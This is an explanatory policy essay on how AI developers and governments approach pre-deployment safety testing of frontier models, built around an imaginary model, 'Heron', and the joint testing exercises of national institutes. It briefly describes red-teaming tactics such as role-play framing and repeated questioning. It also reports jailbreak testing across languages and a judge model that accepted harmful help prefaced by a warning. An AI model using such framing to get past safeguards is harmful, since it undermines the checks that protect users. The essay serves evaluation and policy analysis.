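# Why AI developers want one standard for pre-deployment testing, and what divergent national requirements cost

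## What pre-deployment testing is and how national demands can differ

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Testers check, for example, whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, whether it is skilled at breaking into computer systems, and whether it misbehaves when acting on its own. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Outside organisations also do some, as do a few governments through specialised bodies generally called AI safety institutes.

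Governments' role in pre-deployment testing dates largely from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the summit's chair issued on 2 November, records that ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies backed testing new models before and after deployment. Each government accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models built in its own country, and planned to share the results with countries where the models would be used. Governments elsewhere kept their own powers to protect their citizens, so a country could rely on the home country's tests or insist on its own. The participants promised shared standards only "in due course". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* noted that it was also unclear which models governments would test, or when.

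Much of this is still undecided. In September 2026, representatives of 21 countries, soon joined by nine more, called for mandatory pre-deployment testing and asked governments to coordinate common standards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The leaders of the United States and China did not sign.

### From the end of training to release

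An American company has just finished training Heron, an imaginary model, and plans to sell it in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

The company's own engineers first run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do in a dangerous field. They might give Heron 100 programs, each with one planted security flaw, and count the flaws it finds. They also run safeguard tests, which measure whether refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. A tester might ask for help breaking into a hospital network, get a refusal, and ask again while posing as a novelist researching a plot. Role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning are standard tools of this work, known as red-teaming, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued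 in November 2026 that counting refusals to single questions can miss what happens when a conversation develops over many turns.

Capability evaluations usually need a model's safeguards turned off, since a refusal would otherwise look like an inability, while safeguard tests need them on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), guidance from the international network of government institutes, therefore instructs evaluators to record which setting they used and why.

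Heron's score will also depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. For example, testers might give Heron a command line to work with, or let it produce several answers and keep the best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

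Two honest testers could report scores of 20 and 89 for the same model on the same 100 programs if one allows a single attempt per program and the other allows ten. Suppose Heron has a one-in-five chance of finding any given flaw on a single attempt. With one attempt per program, it will find about 20 of the 100 flaws. With ten independent attempts per program, and credit for any success, its chance on each program is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, so it will find about 89. The gain would disappear if Heron always found the same 20 flaws and never the other 80. A real set of tasks will usually fall somewhere between these two cases.

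Neither figure measures whether Heron makes a person more dangerous, so testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. They might give 100 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, letting 50 use only an internet search engine and the other 50 use the search engine and Heron. If 5 succeed in the first group and 15 in the second, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The uplift would probably look larger if the first group had no search engine, even though Heron would be the same.

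OpenAI says one reason to bring in outside testers is to protect against "self-confirmation", because a company that checks only its own work may find what it expects. Under plans it published in September 2026, several outside evaluations would run in parallel and could last weeks or months, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. The assessors would examine the company's safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use), its most important safeguards, the model's capabilities in the main risk areas, and any serious incident in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

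Government specialists may test Heron at about the same time. UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, and in October 2026 a British minister confirmed that its scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its American counterpart is CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Governments can run some evaluations that private testers mostly cannot, because those evaluations draw on sensitive national-security information that only an authorised public body may handle, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay from about 2024 on the OECD's AI policy website.

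The testers then write their reports. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute asks evaluators to share enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. For Heron, that means reporting at least the exact version tested, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts and the scoring method. The reports should leave out the planted flaws themselves, which could help attackers or leak into the training data of later models.

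The last step is the decision to release, which the developer makes in most cases. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which extra safeguards or duties apply. Heron's developer might set one at 50 flaws out of 100. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. The British government has kept its own testers out of release decisions from the start. It announced in 2023 that its institute would not designate any system "safe" or be responsible for release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*.

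### Five kinds of difference

Suppose three governments each write to Heron's developer to request tests. Their requests can differ in which risks the tests cover, what methods and thresholds they use, who runs them and with what access, and when they take place.

American demands might focus mostly on hacking. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced US models. CAISI's interests extend beyond that framework, and it has also worked on a chemistry test. But a developer that had passed only a hacking test would have no relevant results to show a government mainly worried about biology.

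The 20 and the 89 come from differences in method, and tests described with the same word can still differ in this way. CAISI and the company Scale AI built a chemistry test, DualChem, partly to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports accuracy scores for about 30 models on 600 questions. The models typically got half of them right, and the best got about 67%. By the definitions in NAAIMES, this is closer to a capability evaluation than to an uplift study, which would compare people working with and without the model. Two governments could therefore both say they had tested for uplift in chemistry and have results that can't be compared. Secrecy makes this worse. The White House had still not released its August framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*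 (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not check its method against anyone else's.

Thresholds can differ in level, such as 30 flaws in one country and 50 in another, or in kind. Some laws base duties on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can calculate without testing whether the model is dangerous. This is partly why OpenAI keeps separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, states that it depends on specific legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently.

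How strict a threshold is also depends on the test method. If one country sets its threshold at 50 flaws and allows one attempt per program, while another sets it at 80 and allows ten, Heron would stay under the first threshold with a score of 20 and cross the second with a score of 89. The second country's rule is therefore stricter for Heron, even though its threshold is higher.

Testing also depends on who the tester is and how much access the tester has. With black-box access, a tester sends Heron questions and reads the answers, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model's inner workings. Britain gets its access by agreement. The EU's AI Office has legal guarantees of comprehensive access, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, and can impose sanctions. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets,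 according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two governments could therefore require the same test but differ considerably in how thoroughly they could carry it out.

National demands can also differ in timing. Many developers use their models internally before selling them, so "before deployment" can refer to more than one moment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment to the company's own employees, and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A government that asks to see Heron before public release could therefore first see it well after it has begun working on the developer's own systems. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

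### Duplicate and conflicting demands

These differences do not all do the same harm, though developers tend to complain about them all at once. A duplicate requirement is a demand for evidence that the developer has already produced for another authority. If Washington and London both want Heron's score on the same 100 programs with the same settings, the developer could in principle send one file to both. A conflicting requirement is one the developer cannot meet without violating another or delaying compliance with it. If Washington wants to finish its review before any foreign body sees Heron, and London wants a month with Heron before release, the developer can give London less time than it wants or release later.

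The second case is plausible. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. Britain's access rests on voluntary agreements and the White House reportedly made a request, so the developers seem to have faced conflicting government wishes rather than conflicting laws. Such a conflict could still delay a release.

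Many national demands neither duplicate each other nor conflict. If only the EU asks for a biology test, the test is extra work, but it produces evidence that nobody had before. Some apparent duplicates are also worth keeping. A second team that runs its own hacking test on Heron may try a tool the first team overlooked and raise the score from 20 towards 89. A repeated test is wasteful if the second tester could have learned the same thing from the first tester's report, and developers have an interest in saying that this is the case.

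### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is for the three governments to agree on one common test, with the same programs, number of attempts and scoring. Heron is then tested once, and everyone receives the same score. But a test that everybody uses is hard to keep fresh. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need tests of their own because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning that they do well on familiar questions without being equally good at the underlying task. His company builds such tests for governments, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the problem is real. A common test also gives every country that uses it the same blind spots.

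Governments could instead agree on compatible methods and leave the tests and decisions national. Each would keep its own 100 programs, but all would score and document their runs in the same way. NAAIMES takes roughly this approach. Under its guidance, scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable, but prompts and settings may vary between models when the aim is to measure each one's best performance. Heron would still have to be tested three times, so this saves less work than a common test would. But governments could tell whether the results of 20 and 89 reflect a disagreement about Heron or only a different number of attempts. A modest version of this idea is in the "Paris call", a non-binding, French-led declaration made by several governments and AI companies in November 2026. It includes a public repository of risk assessments in a standardised format, according to Global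 News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*.

Under mutual recognition, the tests need not resemble each other. Britain accepts an American test made under American rules, the United States accepts a British one, and Heron's developer deals with one tester. This could save the most work, but it requires the most trust. Britain would be relying on a centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and whose officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House, as former officials told the Associated Press. Recognition can also run in only one direction. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) put OpenAI's case to the governor of California, and the letter's subject line covers only what the state should accept from others.

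None of the three remedies determines what a government does with the result. Even if every government accepts that Heron finds 89 flaws in ten attempts, they may disagree about how much risk to accept. One may forbid release until the developer adds stronger filters, another may ask only for a published report, and a third may have no rule at all. The institutes' network excluded the interpretation of results from its guidance. OpenAI made the same distinction when it proposed international standards in September 2026, saying they would not automatically create licensing, mandatory pre-release reviews or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A developer could therefore get the common measurements it asks for and still face three different sets of conditions for release. A common rule, however, requires a common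 measure. A ban on releasing models that find more than 50 flaws would allow Heron's release in a country that allows one attempt and block it in a country that allows ten.

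## What developers have asked for since 2024, and their reasons

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not let UK AISI test them first. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without British tests. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He added that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

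A shared standard would address Clegg's complaint about the number of governments that wanted tests, but not Clark's difficulty, which would remain even if Britain were the only country that tested models.

Both men spoke after developers had promised early access to their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made that commitment to UK AISI before the summit. AISI's *Fourth progress report* gave a more positive account than Politico did, saying that the institute had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, because AISI reported testing only one model.

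Clegg's timing was also odd, because Britain and the United States had already agreed on 1 April 2024 to work together on AI safety through their two institutes (UK government, *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, 2024). By November the institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model, according to *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024). Within about seven months of Clark's remark, his own company had therefore taken part in the kind of testing he had called difficult.

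### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

The fullest request for a shared standard came two years later, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, posted on 21 September 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI hoped a global standard would address fragmented national rules, wide differences in countries' technical capacity, and a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful, but whoever is careful alone loses out. NDTV Profit reported OpenAI's argument that countries with different evaluations, reporting duties and definitions of an incident would struggle to compare risks or respond to threats that cross borders.

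OpenAI proposed two mechanisms, one of which would help national and international standards complement each other. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would build on the AI safety institutes of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the UK, and set standards through CAISI and national industry bodies. The list includes two EU members but not the EU's AI Office.

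The other mechanism would provide common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. An OpenAI official told Curi that the company wants these rules to cover incidents in test settings as well as those after release (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, 2026).

Much of the proposal concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), OpenAI's term for AI systems taking over more of the work of developing their successors. Constantin lists three areas for possible standards: how to measure progress towards RSI, when automated research should trigger human review, and how to classify and report incidents. All three may matter a great deal, but none would settle how many attempts a tester should give Heron on each of its 100 programs. For the biology and hacking tests that governments already run, the September proposal mainly offers a forum where standards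 could be worked out.

OpenAI ruled out automatic licences and compulsory review. It also left each government to decide "whether and how" to adopt the standards, so national requirements could diverge again at that stage.

OpenAI argued that the United States should lead because it is at the front of AI development and has influence in finance, trade and defence, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*. It warned that the alternative was to watch a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system take hold". This argument gives Washington a good reason to want the role, but gives India or Kenya much less reason to let the United States have it.

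### How OpenAI got there

OpenAI asked for something much firmer at home. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise to carry it out. CAISI would test both capabilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI also wanted yearly audits built on common standards, so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions, and it wanted the federal law to pre-empt (replace) state laws on the same risks. A day later, OpenAI (2026) included most of these proposals in its public policy agenda, along with a leading American role in setting common international standards.

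Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international version of the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a US-led body that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman cited aviation safety, international finance and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices civilian nuclear energy, as precedents. The offer of technology would give countries a reason to follow the shared standards rather than set their own. But SiliconANGLE pointed out that outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre, whereas inspectors can walk around an enrichment plant.

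Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer linked the domestic and foreign plans in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Under what he called "reverse federalism", states would pass matching laws, Congress would turn them into a national standard, and the United States would promote that standard abroad. The federal government was already testing models for hacking ability before it had finished writing its framework, and he took this to show that both it and the states needed "a consistent and repeatable approach".

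*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) appeared in September, twelve days before the standards proposal. It called for mandatory national rules and for "compatible" international ways to measure capabilities and decide when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from 21 October, is mainly about cybersecurity, but its first aim is again to harmonise the rules on transparency and accountability and strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment.

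OpenAI accepts a compulsory test at home and asks for voluntary standards abroad. The two positions are compatible if foreign governments come to rely on evidence produced in America, and OpenAI seems to have something like this in mind. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company hopes that capable national institutions will "recognize trusted evidence" from one another, which is closer to mutual recognition than to a single common test. It helped found the Appia Foundation partly so that these institutions can trust each other's work. The foundation will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check.

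### Do the reasons hold up?

One reason to want a single standard is to avoid repeated work. OpenAI says it works on cyber testing, evaluation or standards with government bodies in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. If each of those eight and the United States wanted its own run of the same 100 programs, Heron's developer would have to arrange access, answer questions and check results nine times.

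Lehane argued in July that a patchwork of state laws takes resources away from safety, "especially at start-ups and small companies". The point about start-ups is weak, because by September Lehane wanted frontier requirements to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and exempt start-ups would have no tests to repeat. A single standard would save the large laboratories resources, but the public benefits only if they spend those resources on safety, and nothing in OpenAI's proposals obliges them to.

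OpenAI's own record also weakens this reason somewhat. OpenAI credits its work with the American and British institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems. Its June blueprint would let companies bring in more testers alongside CAISI, on the ground that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise. OpenAI seems to object mainly to repeated testing that it has not chosen. Everyone gains from dropping a second test that would find nothing new, but if the test would find something, only the company gains from dropping it.

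Faster release is harder to judge. If a hospital's security staff get Heron a month earlier, they may find the holes in their network before an attacker does. Lehane relied on this point when he wrote that the best tools need to reach government, allies and the defenders of critical infrastructure quickly. This supports giving defenders early access, which a company can do while the tests continue, but it does not show that everybody else should get the model sooner. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had just agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to a group of partners approved by the US government.

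More troubling, OpenAI proposes in the June blueprint a fixed legal deadline for CAISI's evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. With a 60-day deadline, if CAISI finished its hacking tests on day 40 but needed until day 75 for biology, Heron could go on sale on day 60 with no government result on biology.

The deadline has some merit, because without one an understaffed agency could block a release by never finishing its tests. That would amount to the veto that OpenAI doesn't want CAISI to have. The duty would also start only when CAISI was ready for it. But the public would still bear the risk if testing is slow. Allowing an extension when early results are alarming would remove much of this objection.

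Comparable results are the best reason developers give, and the one that serves the public most. Without them, no government could make sense of Heron's 20 and 89. OpenAI says that an assessment should disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they elicited its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. A country with no testing team would gain the most from this. OpenAI gains too, but it takes a risk, because comparable scores let customers and regulators see when a rival's model is safer.

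This reason supports only part of what developers ask for, because they can disclose methods without American leadership or the pre-emption of state laws. Disclosure also assumes that sound methods exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, a critique of the June blueprint, objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on things that do not exist yet, including evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. If a standard is written too early, nine governments could adopt the same poor measure.

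Few people can design a good test of biological uplift, and fewer still are allowed to see classified information about weapons. If every government builds its own team, they will all compete for the same people. Lehane concluded that American states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. That seems right, since one strong laboratory would serve both the public and the companies better than fifty weak ones. But when the question is international, that laboratory shouldn't necessarily be CAISI, which has a small budget. CAISI's access to classified material is an advantage, but foreign governments can't easily check results based on secrets they aren't allowed to see.

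The need for secrecy gives developers their own reason to want few testers. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) can run it without its safeguards, which would harm the public as well as the company. If each outside tester with a copy had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen, going from one tester to nine would raise the risk of a theft from 1% to about 9% (1 − 0.99⁹). But a tester with black-box access never holds the weights, and even white-box testers can work on the developer's own computers. A common security rule for testers could therefore help as much as having fewer of them, and Lehane has asked for consistent federal standards on assessors' security.

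OpenAI wants companies to be able to redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from their public reports. This benefits only the companies, and it makes test results harder to compare, because the more a developer removes about how it tested Heron, the less useful the score is.

The argument for holding rivals to the same rules is again the collective action problem. Suppose Heron and a rival's model both have a weak filter that would take a month to fix. If Heron's developer waits alone, it loses $50 million in sales to the rival. If both wait, neither loses sales to the other. Each company might therefore accept a rule that binds both but refuse to wait alone. OpenAI has described its own position similarly. In an essay of 30 November 2026, it said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing work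 on its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) adds that OpenAI sees shared standards as a way to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind.

The public clearly has an interest in this, but only if the standard is binding. Under a voluntary standard, Heron's developer would learn what its rival was doing, but the $50 million would not change. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared standards among laboratories to building codes and fire standards, but builders generally have to obey those.

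Information alone could even weaken safeguards. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a clause, learning that a rival has dropped a safeguard gives a developer reason to consider dropping its own. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

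Legal certainty became a pressing concern in the summer of 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, and that the company restored Fable 5 around the start of July. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that the supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. This is bad for the public as well as for Anthropic, because outsiders can't check whether officials are applying an unwritten requirement fairly or whether it makes anyone safer.

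But the uncertainty here came only from the US government. Even if Britain and the EU had adopted identical tests in 2025, Anthropic would still have had to withdraw its models. The US government could have fixed this by publishing its rules, without consulting other countries.

### Where the companies disagree

Developers disagree about whether a single standard should come from a regulator, a testing organisation or a forum. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which sets binding rules for American aircraft. SiliconANGLE contrasts this with the standard-setting forum that Altman described. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create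 an AI standards body*. All three would start with the United States. The choice matters for Heron because a regulator could stop its release, while a forum could only publish a standard for testing it.

Meta and Microsoft initially took different positions on foreign testing. Clegg treated the American institute as Meta's main counterpart and other countries' institutes as a burden. Microsoft, by promising UK AISI early access, had accepted in principle that a foreign government could examine its models before release.

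Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about whether they may cooperate. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the big laboratories could break American competition law by restricting output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, but Lehane thought none was necessary. In June, however, OpenAI's blueprint had asked policymakers for "legal certainty" so that developers could share evaluation methods and lessons from incidents.

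### A plea for weaker rules?

Some critics think the campaign is self-serving. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them". He worries that the leaders will write rules that preserve their lead. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has his own interest in the matter, but he could still be right, because a company that helps write a test can start preparing for it earlier than one that doesn't.

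Other critics worry more about enforcement. According to SiliconANGLE, analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in the summer that the G7 group of rich democracies should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. The September proposal does not meet that condition because it leaves adoption to each government.

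OpenAI has responded to both concerns. It says the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that independent experts, academics and developers of open models should have a say, according to Constantin. On the concern that the standards would be weak, Lehane wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place", and supported this by endorsing four more California bills. Among other things, the bills would create a process for designating independent risk assessors and impose duties on AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, but changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

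The endorsements are evidence that OpenAI will accept additional duties. But two months earlier Lehane was warning states against "policy creep", and under the June blueprint a federal law would eventually replace state rules on the same frontier risks.

The effect of a common standard depends on whether governments may set stricter rules of their own. Suppose the standard requires stronger safeguards for any model that finds 50 of the 100 flaws in ten attempts, and one government would rather act at 30. It could do so if the standard were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Internationally, OpenAI's proposal is neither, because governments could adopt the standard, tighten it or ignore it. Within the United States, pre-emption would make the federal rule a ceiling for the states. The critics therefore have a stronger case against OpenAI's domestic plans than against its international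 ones, though the strength of their domestic case depends on how strict Congress makes the federal rule. OpenAI wrote in June that existing state laws should be the foundation of the federal law and "not its endpoint". If Congress took that advice, a state could lose the power to go further and still end up with stricter rules than it has now.

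## The same models tested by several countries' institutes

The best reason developers gave for a single standard was that it would make results comparable. Governments have some evidence of how comparable their own results are, because their institutes have run the same tests on the same models and compared the scores.

Most of this work comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Swift (2024), in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting*, reported that a key theme of the meeting was avoiding a "patchwork" of national regimes. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain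 its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then they had completed three joint exercises. They ran each one to learn about methods and did not use the results to decide whether any model was safe to release.

### One maths test, three scores

In the pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. One of them, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the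 British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test.

The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how the scoring programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Either setting can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability at maths. If the correct answer is 1200 and the model writes "$1,200", a program that accepts only "1200" marks it wrong. If the limit stops the model halfway through its working, it never writes an answer.

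The correction raised Llama's score by 6.3 points, enough to reverse a ranking. If a rival model truly scored 93%, Llama would have been about three points behind it on Singapore's first result and about three points ahead on the corrected one.

The British and American scores stayed 1.6 points apart. The network gave margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5 but didn't say how it had calculated them. If they are standard errors and the runs were independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least this large only about one time in twenty, so some small difference in method may have remained after the debugging. For instance, the British team seems to have used different worked examples.

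The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The scores combine how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model included.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
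| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

None of the teams had made a mistake. On the listed settings, Singapore and Britain differed only in the four worked examples, and their scores were 4.2 points apart. The American team added reasoning and detailed instructions, spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark, and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. The British score measures how well the model reads with ordinary instructions, and the American score how well it reads after somebody has worked on them. Both are useful, but a government would learn very little by comparing the American score for Llama with the British score for another model.

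Tuning a prompt can also inflate a score. Suppose Heron has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. A tester who tries 20 prompts on those questions will get scores scattered around 50, typically within about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will average about 59. The tester may believe that the top-scoring prompt is better, but it would score about 50 on new questions.

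In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It tells evaluators to experiment on two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70–80% of the set, and report a score only from the remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at beforehand. This makes the score fairer but noisier. If a tester holds back 25 of the 100 questions, the standard error is 10 points, so two careful institutes could report 40 and 60 for the same model. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions can avoid most of this noise.

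### Ten languages and one automatic judge

Only the American team ran the pilot's third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. Llama did best in English, but the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have made the comparison unfair to the other languages. The network took up this problem in its second exercise, published in February 2025.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Another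 AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then speakers of the language judged it again.

Human evaluators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though English privacy safeguards were weaker than those in some other languages. Testing only in English would have missed much of this. At least one of the models responded acceptably to jailbreaking attempts only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

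The automatic judge was also much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% of English ones. Its most common error was accepting a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted the response, but the human reviewer rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

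This complicates NAAIMES's rule that scoring must always be comparable. Even if Japan and Britain use the same automatic judge with the same instructions, Japan's result may contain several times as many scoring errors as Britain's. NAAIMES partly deals with this by asking evaluators to check a sample of the automatic judge's scores against human ones, but they have to do this for each language.

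Human judges apply their own country's rules. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the legal and cultural situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid in that context. More precise scoring rules would not remove this difference, because the countries disagree about what counts as harm.

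The exercise also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. France supplied a benchmark it had built for its own use, and Britain ran it along with Cybench, a public one. Agreeing on all the prompts beforehand made review faster than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Testing agents

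The network published its third exercise in July 2025. It tested agents, which are models that use tools and carry out several steps on their own. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain as participants, but not the United States.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it carried out a malicious request but could also fail by refusing a harmless one or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks.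 Another institute that ran the same tasks but counted only harmful actions as failures could report that the same models were much safer.

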